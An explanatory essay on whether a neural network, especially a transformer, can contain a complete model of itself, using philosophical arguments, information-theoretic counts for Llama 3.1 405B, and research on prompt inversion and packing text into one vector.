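# Can a neural network contain a complete model of itself? Finite width, self-reference and compressed self-models

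## What would it mean for a neural network to contain a complete model of itself?

A self-model is a representation inside a system that stands for some aspect of that system and that the system's other parts can use. One example is a person's sense of where their limbs are. Philosophers asked whether a finite thing could contain a full description of itself long before artificial neural networks existed, and the question now arises for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. One argument against a complete self-model in a transformer is that the network passes its working information through a vector of fixed length. The whole network contains far more numbers than that vector, so any model of the network that the vector carries must leave something out. Whether this argument works depends on what the self-model is supposed to describe completely.

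### One token's path through a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. As an example, we can follow the last token of "The capital of France is", which is "is", through the model.

The network first looks up a vector for "is" in a table, a step called embedding. From then on, this position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass all their results to one another through it. The stream's width is its number of coordinates, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

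Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each position separately. An attention head computes how strongly the position of "is" should draw on each position up to and including its own. If xⱼ is the stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from position i to position j, the head adds the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ·W·xⱼ to the stream at position i, where W is a fixed matrix. A head can therefore carry information about "France" to the position of "is". The feed-forward part multiplies the stream at each position by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number (setting negative ones to zero, for instance), multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the layer's neurons.

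At the start, the stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a single matrix multiplication, called the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets a high score.

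The weights are the entries of the network's matrices and tables. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular text, including the stream, the neurons and the attention strengths. A feature is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. It can be as ordinary as the part of speech of the current word or as abstract as the fact that the model is being tested. A network can represent more features than its stream has coordinates by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

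A network small enough to check by hand makes the later distinctions easier to see. Its stream has three coordinates, which start at (a, b, 0), where a and b are inputs with the value 0 or 1. It has no attention, only one feed-forward layer with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The layer adds h₁ − 2h₂ to the third coordinate, and that coordinate is the output.

| Inputs (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Stream at the end | Output |
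|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each neuron has three incoming weights, one constant and three outgoing weights, so the network has a width of 3 and 14 weights in all, half of which are zero.

### Being in a state and representing it

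One easy way to get a complete self-model is to count the system as a model of itself, since the stream's state fixes every fact about the stream. Information theory doesn't rule this out. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, the mutual information I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If Y is X itself, no uncertainty remains, so I(X, X) = H(X), the largest possible value. The same is true of any object, so by this measure even a stone is a perfect model of itself.

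The stone makes no use of the information. Yetman therefore also requires that the system be able to exploit the information, that doing so make some robust behaviour possible, and that the state help cause that behaviour. In his example, a map of Toronto represents the streets for someone who can navigate by it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map can be rough, since a stand-in need not be a perfect model of its object.

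In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. They distinguish between a state that only carries information, one that holds it in a usable format, and one that the system actually uses. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout (a procedure that recovers a feature's value from a pattern of activity) can extract it.

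We can widen the small network by adding a fourth coordinate, r, to which the second neuron also writes its value. Then r carries information about the neuron in the simplest possible format. If no later layer reads r, the network has a record that it does not use. Even if a later layer does read r, it could instead represent a fact about the input, because r equals 1 exactly when the second neuron is active and also exactly when both inputs are 1. An experimenter could distinguish the two interpretations by forcing the neuron on while the inputs are (1, 0) and checking whether r becomes 1.

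Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, would not count even that as introspection. They point out that a program that labels a text as positive or negative reads its answer off its hidden states, yet nobody concludes that it introspects on its representation of sentiment. They compare what is missing to reflection in programming languages, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as compute with them. Their standard is stricter than the definition of a self-model at the head of this section. The looser definition is a better starting point for questions about limits, because no stricter kind of self-model can supply information that is missing from the stream. But even a network that carries a full record of something may have no part that treats the record as being about the network.

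### Complete about what?

A self-model is complete if a reader could recover from it every fact of a stated kind about the system. The kind has to be stated because a description can include every fact of one kind but leave out facts of another.

The self-model could be complete in the sense that it specifies every weight. For the small network, this means 14 numbers and where each one belongs. Anyone who has these and knows the rule for running the network can work out everything else in the table.

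A self-model could be complete about the momentary activations, the network's values during a single run. With inputs (1, 1), these are the stream and the neuron values 2 and 1. The stream ends this run as it began, at (1, 1, 0), because the contributions of the two neurons cancel. The output alone does not distinguish this run from the one with inputs (0, 0), in which neither neuron was active. A description is lossy if it maps different states to the same value, as the output does here.

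Input-output behaviour is a third target, and a complete model of it is a list of which output goes with which input. This list does not determine the weights. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing one changes the weights and the activations but leaves the list the same. In the small network the list has four rows. In a language model it is too long to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. The weights are a very short description of that list, but a reader must run the network to get any row of it.

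Finally, a self-model could describe the network's general traits. For the small network, these include the facts that the order of the inputs makes no difference and that the output is never above 1. For a language model, they might include that it can translate French or that it tends to get long multiplications wrong. Such facts summarise a network's behaviour but don't fully determine it, and many different networks share them. A self-model could be complete in a limited sense by including every trait on some short agreed list.

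### Royce's map of England

The best-known illustration of the problem with exact self-description comes from the American philosopher Josiah Royce, in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, an essay in the first volume of *The World and the Individual* (1899). Royce imagines a map of England drawn on a levelled patch of English ground. A rough map would pose no problem, but a map that must show every marking on the surface of England must also show itself, because it is one of those markings. It must therefore contain a map of itself, which must contain another, and so on forever. If any map in the series had no map inside it, the map-maker would have failed to follow the rule.

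Peters (2008), in *Resemblance made absolutely exact*, places the map in Royce's quarrel with the British idealist F. H. Bradley and shows how Royce drew on the new mathematics of infinite sets to argue that an endless series can be perfectly definite. Royce did not offer the map as a proof of impossibility. The mathematician Richard Dedekind had defined an infinite system as one whose elements pair off one to one with those of a proper part of it, as the whole numbers do with the odd numbers. Royce thought the universe as a whole had this structure.

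Networks are finite, and by Dedekind's definition a finite set cannot be paired one-to-one with only part of itself, just as seven things cannot be paired with five of them. Making the network bigger doesn't help. To hold each of its 14 weights in a separate stream coordinate, the small network needs 14 new coordinates, which brings its width to 17. But every new coordinate gives each neuron one more incoming and one more outgoing weight, so the network now has 70 weights, not counting whatever sets the new coordinates to their values. Making room for those 70 raises the count to 294. Each enlargement adds more weights than it makes room for, so the network can never hold them all.

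Royce's regress applies to activity as well as maps. If a network had to report everything it was doing while reporting, the report would have to cover the work of producing the report, then the work of producing that part, and so on. The regress arises only when a report must include itself, so an account of a computation that has already finished avoids it, though it is open to other objections.

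The regress depends on requiring a separate part of the model for every part of the thing modelled, and a description doesn't have to meet that requirement. All 56 weights that the first enlargement added to the small network can be zero as long as nothing reads the new coordinates, and the five words "every other weight is zero" then describe them all. Royce saw that his map has a short description too, because the whole endless series expresses a single plan to draw an exact map of the surface on this spot. The plan can be stated in one sentence, although the resulting map could not be drawn in full anywhere in England. Computer programs known as quines use a related method to print their own complete source code. The regress therefore rules out an exact copy at full scale, but it allows a compressed description or one that the system generates piece by piece when needed.

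### Hayek's argument from complexity

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to turn the intuition into a proof about brains. He held that explaining an event means building a model of it by sorting its elements into classes. He measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and the sorting apparatus's complexity by the number of objects it can respond to differently. An object that may or may not belong to each of ten classes is one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible kinds, and the apparatus has to tell them all apart. The apparatus must therefore be more complex than anything it sorts. Hayek concluded that no explaining agent can fully explain an object as complex as itself, and that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

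He illustrated the point with a calculating machine whose highest possible result is 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways to get that result by adding two different numbers, and nearly as many ways to get the result just below it, so the number of distinct calculations the machine can perform is far larger than any number it can display.

The weak point in Hayek's argument is its choice of measures. Hayek compares the number of properties the object has with the number of responses the apparatus can make. The second number is always larger, because n yes-or-no properties give 2ⁿ combinations. Yet n two-valued coordinates are enough to distinguish all 2ⁿ combinations. In the small network, for example, the inputs have two properties and four combinations, and two coordinates of the stream distinguish all four. An apparatus that could model any possible system would have to be richer than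 each of them, but a self-model has to describe only one system. The calculating machine can't show the count in ordinary notation, but a rough figure written with an exponent would fit on its display.

Hayek also conceded that a brain could have what he called an explanation of the principle of its own working, as distinct from an explanation of detail. Someone can understand clockwork in this way without being able to say where the hands of a particular clock will stand. He even allowed that people who knew the principle might build a machine that reproduced and predicted the brain's action. That leaves only his claim that a brain cannot explain itself in detail, and supporting that claim requires a better count than the one he gave.

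### Size and self-reference

Two separate arguments based on this material appear in recent writing on AI. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety research group, contains both.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues from size that an agent which modelled its whole environment in detail would also have to model itself in detail, so its self-model would be as big as the agent: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that if a system can preserve only a finite amount of information about itself, its self-model must represent some distinct internal states as the same. This counting argument is strongest against a complete model of the network's momentary activations, which are numerous and change with every token. It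 is weaker against a model of the weights, since a short rule may generate a long list of numbers, and weaker still against a model of behaviour, which the weights already compress. It has no force against a short list of general traits. Demski and Garrabrant also note that an agent smaller than its world might hold the right laws and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly.

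The argument from self-reference would apply even to a network with unlimited room. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. No map can be right, however large the paper. The corresponding case for a network is a prediction of its own output that it can consult before producing that output. Logicians call proofs built on such cases diagonal arguments. These arguments apply to the network's behaviour, not to fixed weights or the activations of a finished computation, which do not change when someone describes them.

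## How much larger is a transformer's state than its residual stream?

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, is a good example for quantifying the argument from size because Meta published its design. Researchers also still use it to study self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports an experiment that added vectors to the model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

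### Counting the weights

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a width of 16,384 and 126 layers for its largest model. At 16 bits per number, a common storage format, one residual stream vector takes 16,384 × 16 = 262,144 bits, or 32 kilobytes. That is about a dozen pages of plain text.

The same configuration determines the number of weights. Each layer has 128 attention heads. A head turns the stream at the current position into a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier position. The comparison determines how much of a third vector, the value, the head carries over from that earlier position. Each of these vectors has 128 numbers, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Every head has its own queries, but groups of heads share keys and values, so a layer computes only eight keys and eight values per position.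 The feed-forward part uses three matrices, one more than the simple version described earlier, because each of its 53,248 units multiplies two numbers.

| Part of one layer | Size of the matrices | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 16,384 × 16,384 | 0.27 |
| Keys and values | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 0.03 |
| Attention output | 16,384 × 16,384 | 0.27 |
| Feed-forward | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2.62 |
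| Whole layer | | 3.19 |

The 126 layers contain 401.6 billion weights. The embedding and unembedding tables each have a row of 16,384 numbers for every one of the 128,000 tokens, which adds 4.2 billion. The total is 405.8 billion, which agrees with the model's name. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 6.5 trillion bits, or 812 gigabytes, about 25 million times as much as one stream vector.

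Larger models have larger ratios. Most of a layer's weights are in matrices whose dimensions both grow with the stream's width, so doubling that width roughly quadruples the weights in each layer. The 8-billion-weight model in the same family has a width of 4,096 and a ratio of about 2 million, and the 70-billion-weight model has a width of 8,192 and a ratio of about 8.5 million. Even with a stream of 40,000 coordinates, a model with a trillion weights would have a ratio of 25 million.

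### Counting one token's activations

The model computes far fewer activations for a single token than it has weights. Each layer writes to the stream twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part, so the stream at one position takes 253 successive values, including its initial one.

| Activations at one position | Per layer | All layers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the stream | 32,768 | 4.15 |
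| Queries | 16,384 | 2.06 |
| Keys and values | 2,048 | 0.26 |
| Feed-forward units | 53,248 | 6.71 |
| Total without attention strengths | | 13.18 |

These 13 million numbers would fill 804 stream vectors. The number of attention strengths grows with the amount of preceding text, because each head computes one for every position up to and including the current token's. For the thousandth token, they add another 16 million numbers, bringing the total to about 1,800 stream vectors. At the model's maximum length of 128,000 tokens, the last token alone has about 2 billion attention strengths, and the total is more than 125,000 times the size of the stream.

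This second count is weaker evidence than the first. The network computes queries, keys, values and feed-forward units from the stream, and attention strengths from queries and keys, so these activations cannot vary independently. Anyone with the weights and the text could recompute them all. The activations therefore have far fewer possible states than the same number of independent values would, and the argument from size depends on the number of states.

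### The pigeonhole argument

Suppose a system has M possible states and one of its parts has K possible states, where K is smaller than M. A self-model held in that part assigns one state of the part to each state of the system. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two states of the system must be assigned the same state of the part, and some state of the part must represent at least M/K states of the system. No method that reads only the part, linear or not, can distinguish between system states that share a representation.

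The small network from the previous section had 14 weights and a stream of three coordinates. If each weight and each coordinate could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁴ possible networks but only eight stream states to describe them, so at least one state would have to describe 2,048 or more networks. For Llama 3.1 405B, the stream has at most 2 to the power of 262,144 states, while the weights have about 2 to the power of 6.5 trillion possible settings.

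The argument requires finite precision. With unlimited decimal places, a single number could hold all the weights with their digits interleaved. For example, 0.12 and 0.34 would become 0.1324, and a reader who knows the rule could separate them again. A 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it can encode only a few digits this way.

The argument also concerns a range of possible networks, whereas one particular network can have a very short description. The 14-character name "Llama 3.1 405B" identifies all 405.8 billion weights, but only for someone who already has a copy of the file. The later layers that read the residual stream are made of weights, but they cannot look those weights up as data, so a name in the stream would not give them the value of any weight.

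### Are most of the weights redundant?

Many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so a description of the computation could need fewer than 6.5 trillion bits. For example, reordering a layer's 53,248 feed-forward units, along with their weights, leaves the layer's computation exactly the same. There are about 2 to the power of 759,000 possible orders, so the description could leave out 759,000 bits per layer, or 96 million bits in all. That is 365 times the capacity of the stream vector, but less than 0.002% of the bits in the weights.

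Other redundancy depends on what training has put into the weights, and researchers have measured it by testing how much a network can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The team calculated how many bits each trained model would save when used to compress its dataset. The saving grew with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no additional data. They regard their figures as a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the weights.

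Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies giving details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 100 appearances, models with simpler feed-forward layers stored 1.3 times as much as models with gated layers like Llama's. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

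*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a later measurement below that range, 0.78 bits per weight, for small transformers that had to memorise random labels.

These experiments measure stored training data, but they also set a minimum length for a complete description of the weights. Anyone who could recover the weights from a description could also recover the random data stored in them, and random data cannot be compressed. The description must therefore have at least as many bits as the data. If the same rates hold for Llama 3.1 405B, the count becomes:

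| Bits per weight | Total (trillions of bits) | Multiple of one stream vector |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (storage format) | 6.49 | 24.8 million |
| 3.6 (random sequences) | 1.46 | 5.6 million |
| 2 (facts seen 1,000 times) | 0.81 | 3.1 million |
| 1 (facts seen 100 times) | 0.41 | 1.5 million |
| 0.78 (random labels) | 0.32 | 1.2 million |

This is a long extrapolation, because the networks that Morris and colleagues trained on random sequences had at most 20 million weights. A model trained on ordinary text may also store less information per weight than one that has to memorise noise. But the comparison already favours the stream by counting all 16 bits of every coordinate as usable. Even then, a single stream vector could hold the information in the weights only if they contained no more than one bit for every 1.5 million weights.

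Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward weights. A complete self-model would have to include the idle weights too, because they also hold knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per weight than an ordinary model, although it used just 8.8% of its weights at a time.

### Breuer's theorem

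The pigeonhole argument has a counterpart in physics. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or partly random.

The proof relies on the observer's reading being a state of the observer. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the observer's state is the same in both, and so is the reading. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by counting degrees of freedom, the quantities that can vary independently. The observer has fewer of them than the whole system.

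The theorem assumes that two such states exist, but they don't if the observer's state determines everything else, as the inputs a and b do in the small network. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) makes a related criticism of a theorem of this form. An apparatus may have enough room to encode the rest of the system, yet nobody can tell from the apparatus alone whether its state is correlated with the rest. The paper calls the requirement behind the theorem "highly contentious". A working thermometer carries information about the temperature even though nobody can tell from the thermometer alone that it works.

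For a transformer, the assumption clearly holds for the weights, and the count shows that a vast number of different networks must share any given stream vector. The assumption is less certain for the activations of one trained network, because the fixed weights make those activations depend on one another.

### Can a supervising part represent the whole?

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that a system still cannot represent itself completely if it adds a component to monitor the others. They treat any two interacting systems as exchanging a finite number of bits across a boundary, with neither having access to what lies beyond it. To interpret m of those bits, a component needs internal machinery that acts as a standard of comparison, as a metre stick does for lengths. Except in trivial cases, this machinery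 has more than m two-valued degrees of freedom. The component therefore reads too few bits to count the parts of its own machinery, and it cannot determine how that machinery would respond to every input. A second component that inspected the first would have the same limitation and would itself need to be described.

For non-quantum systems, they derive the result from a theorem by Moore about black boxes, devices that an observer can study only through their inputs and outputs. No finite number of finite-resolution tests can establish which function the box computes. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program computes, even when its code is available. Rice's theorem has less force here because a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has a finite, though enormous, table of inputs and outputs.

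One of their examples is a neural network in training. Each weight affects only its own connection, and each unit passes its activation only to the units after it, so no component has access to the network's architecture or to the function it computes. The authors conclude that a network cannot represent to itself whether it is being trained. This seems too strong under the definition of a self-model used here, because an engineer could add an input that is 1 during training and 0 afterwards, and later layers could use it. The authors reply that such a signal would have no effect because it would be constant within each mode, but it could still distinguish the two modes. The network could not, however, verify from the inside that the signal means what the engineer intended.

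The theorem allows for this. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin say explicitly that systems can have models of themselves, but they rule out a system using its own observations to build or test a complete self-model.

A digital network meets most of their assumptions. It is finite, and during a single pass its layers affect one another only through the stream and attention. It does not need to meet the quantum assumptions, because the version based on Moore's theorem is enough. But a network can also get information about itself without observation. Anyone with access to its weights can copy them exactly without disturbing them, so an engineer could give the network a correct description of itself, although a complete one would still be too large for a single stream vector.

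### Room outside a single vector

By this count, one stream vector at one moment cannot hold a description of all the weights. But a transformer has a stream at every position, and attention can draw on the keys and values of all earlier positions. In Llama 3.1 405B, the keys and values total 258,048 numbers per token across the 126 layers. For a text of 128,000 tokens, they take up about 0.53 trillion bits, a twelfth of the storage used by the weights. If each weight holds only 2 bits of information, the keys and values have about two thirds of the capacity needed for a complete description, and a text 50% longer would provide nearly all of it.

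If we include every layer's versions of the stream, the total for such a text is about 9 trillion bits, more than the weights take up. No single layer could read all of it, because each write replaces the previous version. Having enough room also doesn't mean that a trained network uses it for a self-description, because the same vectors have to carry whatever the network needs to process the text. A description produced over many steps has no fixed length limit if something outside the network stores the earlier parts.

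## If the network's state can be recomputed from its input, is anything lost?

The pigeonhole argument is weaker for the activations of one trained network than for its weights, because the input tokens determine every activation. The input includes the model's own output, since each token it generates is fed back in. The network can therefore be in no more states than there are possible input texts, however many activations it computes. If there are few enough texts, one stream vector could have a different value for each, and anyone who knew the weights could work out all the other activations from that vector.

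### Counting prompts

The vocabulary of Llama 3.1 405B has 128,256 entries, so each token carries at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens carries at most 16,969 bits. The model computes more than 13 billion activations while reading that prompt, and the prompt determines all of them. One stream vector has 262,144 nominal bits, about 15 times as many as the prompt. There are therefore far fewer prompts of this length than possible stream states, so the pigeonhole argument does not apply here.

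The inequality reverses when the prompt reaches 262,144 / 16.97 ≈ 15,449 tokens. From that length on, there are more possible prompts than stream states, so some prompts must share a vector. At the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens, a prompt can carry 2.17 million bits, or 8.3 times the capacity of the vector.

The objection is sound for prompts of ordinary length, but it assumes the weights are known. Someone who has only the stream vector cannot rerun the network, so the objection doesn't affect the earlier count, in which the weights outnumber the stream's bits by a factor of millions. In the small network, the stream still contains the inputs a and b at the end of a run. A reader who knows the 14 weights can compute both neurons from a and b, but without the weights these inputs give no information about the neurons.

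### Do hidden states keep the prompt?

Even with room for the prompt, the stream may not retain it, because attention blends many positions into one and several other steps in a transformer can map different vectors to the same result. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector at the last position. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective.

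The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two prompts as a function of the weights. The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different final vectors. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, one attention head can carry that token to the last position. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final vector. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with none. The result covers all pairs of prompts up to a given length at once, because there are finitely many.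 An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output, in which different prompts almost never give exactly the same next-token probabilities.

The theorem assumes activations with unlimited decimal places, the same assumption that allowed a single number to hold all the weights. It holds for any maximum prompt length, but above 15,449 tokens, 16-bit coordinates make collisions unavoidable. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real models keep prompts apart.

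Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-position vectors in each model, and found no two vectors the same. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the most similar vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, ran a similar search on Llama 3 and Qwen models and varied the precision. Rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused a small number. As the prompts got longer, the hardest pairs to separate also moved closer together relative to the number of tokens they differed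 in. Both effects are in the direction the count predicts.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, can recover one token at a time because the stream at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It tries candidates for the first token, running the model on each, until one reproduces the observed vector. It then keeps that token and searches for the next in the same way. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

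In this experiment, SIPIT reads the stream at all 20 positions, so each vector has to supply only one new token, or about 16 bits. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the whole prompt can be recovered from a single vector. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector to future work.

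### Packing 1,500 tokens into one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much text one vector can hold. For each text, the researchers placed an extra vector in front, froze the model's weights, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text token by token. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream is 4,096 coordinates wide, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens and sequences of randomly chosen words of up to 792 tokens.

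They required 99% accuracy, but the model was given the correct earlier tokens at every prediction. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that when the model had to continue from its own output, vectors made for 1,568 tokens gave an average accuracy of only 40%, because one wrong token near the start throws off everything after it. They instead lengthened the text one token at a time and stopped when they could no longer reconstruct it perfectly. The resulting vectors held 1,438 tokens on average.

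These token counts overstate what the vector stores, since a language model can predict much of a book without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. At 16 bits per coordinate, the vector nominally holds 65,536 bits, so the model could use about 7% of them.

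If the same fraction applied to Llama 3.1 405B, one stream vector would hold about 18,000 bits. The crossover for prompts of random tokens would then fall from 15,449 tokens to about 1,100. Book text, which needs about 3 bits per token under the 8B model, would reach the limit at about 6,000 tokens. These figures are rough because the fraction varies a good deal between models and the search may miss better vectors. But they suggest that the nominal count overstates the stream's usable capacity, and that real prompts often exceed what a single vector can hold in a form the model can decode.

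The packed vectors also came from an outside search that ran the model many times for each text. This shows that such vectors exist, but not that a transformer produces one when it reads a text normally.

### Information that a reader can use

A self-model, as defined at the start, has to be something that other parts of the system can use. The results so far concern what someone with the weights, plenty of time and a copy of the model could extract, which may be more than the system itself can use. Mutual information ignores this difference. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with messages encrypted by RSA, a standard cipher, when the encryption key is public. The encrypted text and the original determine each other, so they carry the same information about, say, whether the sender plans to attack, but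 an interceptor who cannot break the cipher does no better than guessing.

Their definition makes the reader explicit. Let V be the set of prediction rules the reader can apply. A rule f in V looks at x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. Then:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y) is the same quantity for rules that do not receive x as input. The usable information I_V is the number of bits by which seeing x improves the reader's best predictions. If V contains every possible rule, I_V equals ordinary mutual information.

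In the small network, let x be the two inputs and y the output, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and suppose all four input pairs are equally likely. The inputs determine the output, so an unrestricted reader gets 1 bit from them. If the reader can only take a weighted sum of the inputs and convert it into a probability, no choice of weights beats answering "50%" every time, so the usable information is 0. Once the network has written its result into the third coordinate, the same restricted reader can get the full bit from that coordinate.

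Computation has therefore created usable information. Ordinary mutual information can never grow like this, because processing a signal cannot add to the information it carries about something else. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea with pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret number into a long sequence. The sequence contains no more information than the short number, but no fast procedure can distinguish it from random digits, so it is just as unpredictable to a reader with limited computing power.

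Limits on computation weaken the objection from recomputation. With unlimited computing power, the 13 billion activations provide at most 16,969 bits of information, but the network's later layers can do very little computation. For them, a particular neuron's value may be new information even when the residual stream contains the full prompt.

How much can be recovered from a vector depends on the model decoding it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, briefly retrained each shortened model and searched for the best vectors for it. The model could recover 119 tokens from one vector with a single layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36.

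The researchers also tested whether a packed vector was useful for other tasks. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible of four continuations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% with the original text. Adding a packed version of the same text in front of it lowered the score to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy dropped almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Because the original text was still available in the HellaSwag test, the lower score is stronger evidence that the vector interferes with the model than that the packed information is useless. But it fits the researchers' interpretation that such a vector steers the model into reciting the text without encoding its meaning in the model's usual format. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers raised the HellaSwag score again,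 but the model could no longer reconstruct the text.

Recovering an activation from a stream vector can take two steps, first finding the prompt and then running the network on it again. Both steps take a lot of computation. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower relative of SIPIT on GPT-2. For each token, it made up to 2,000 adjustments and then checked up to 10,000 candidates. It recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly and took about 27 seconds per token, compared with 0.65 seconds for SIPIT on the same hardware. SIPIT also has to run the model repeatedly for every token.

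In Llama 3.1 405B, the stream after layer 100 may well determine the activations of the neurons in layer 90. But computing those activations from the prompt took 90 layers, and only 26 remain. There may be a shortcut that lets the later layers recover some of them. The network can also copy a few values into the stream when it computes them, as the small network did with the added coordinate r. But access to the prompt doesn't guarantee that the later layers can recover every activation.

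### Running a network inside a network

A network would not need shortcuts if it could run a copy of itself as a subroutine. In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023), Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues give the best-known construction for running one transformer inside another. They wanted to know whether a language model could learn from the examples in its prompt by training a smaller model inside itself. The outer transformer has just under 2 billion weights. In a single pass, it runs an inner transformer with 125 million, trains it briefly on the first part of the text and uses the updated version on the rest.

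The simulator cannot change its own weights during a run, so it must hold the simulated weights as activations. Panigrahi and colleagues supply them at each layer in extra vectors placed in front of the text. Attention already computes dot products (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) between pairs of positions, and the simulation uses these to multiply matrices by vectors. If one position holds a row of a simulated matrix and the other holds the simulated model's stream, their dot product is one coordinate of the matrix's product with the stream. The simulated stream is 768 coordinates wide. Each extra vector holds four rows of that width, so the simulator's stream is 3,072 coordinates wide, and one 768 × 768 matrix takes 192 extra vectors.

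The simulated training worked about as well as ordinary training. On seven text-classification tasks with 32 examples each, the small model averaged 50.5% without training, 74.6% with ordinary training and 76.4% when the simulator trained it.

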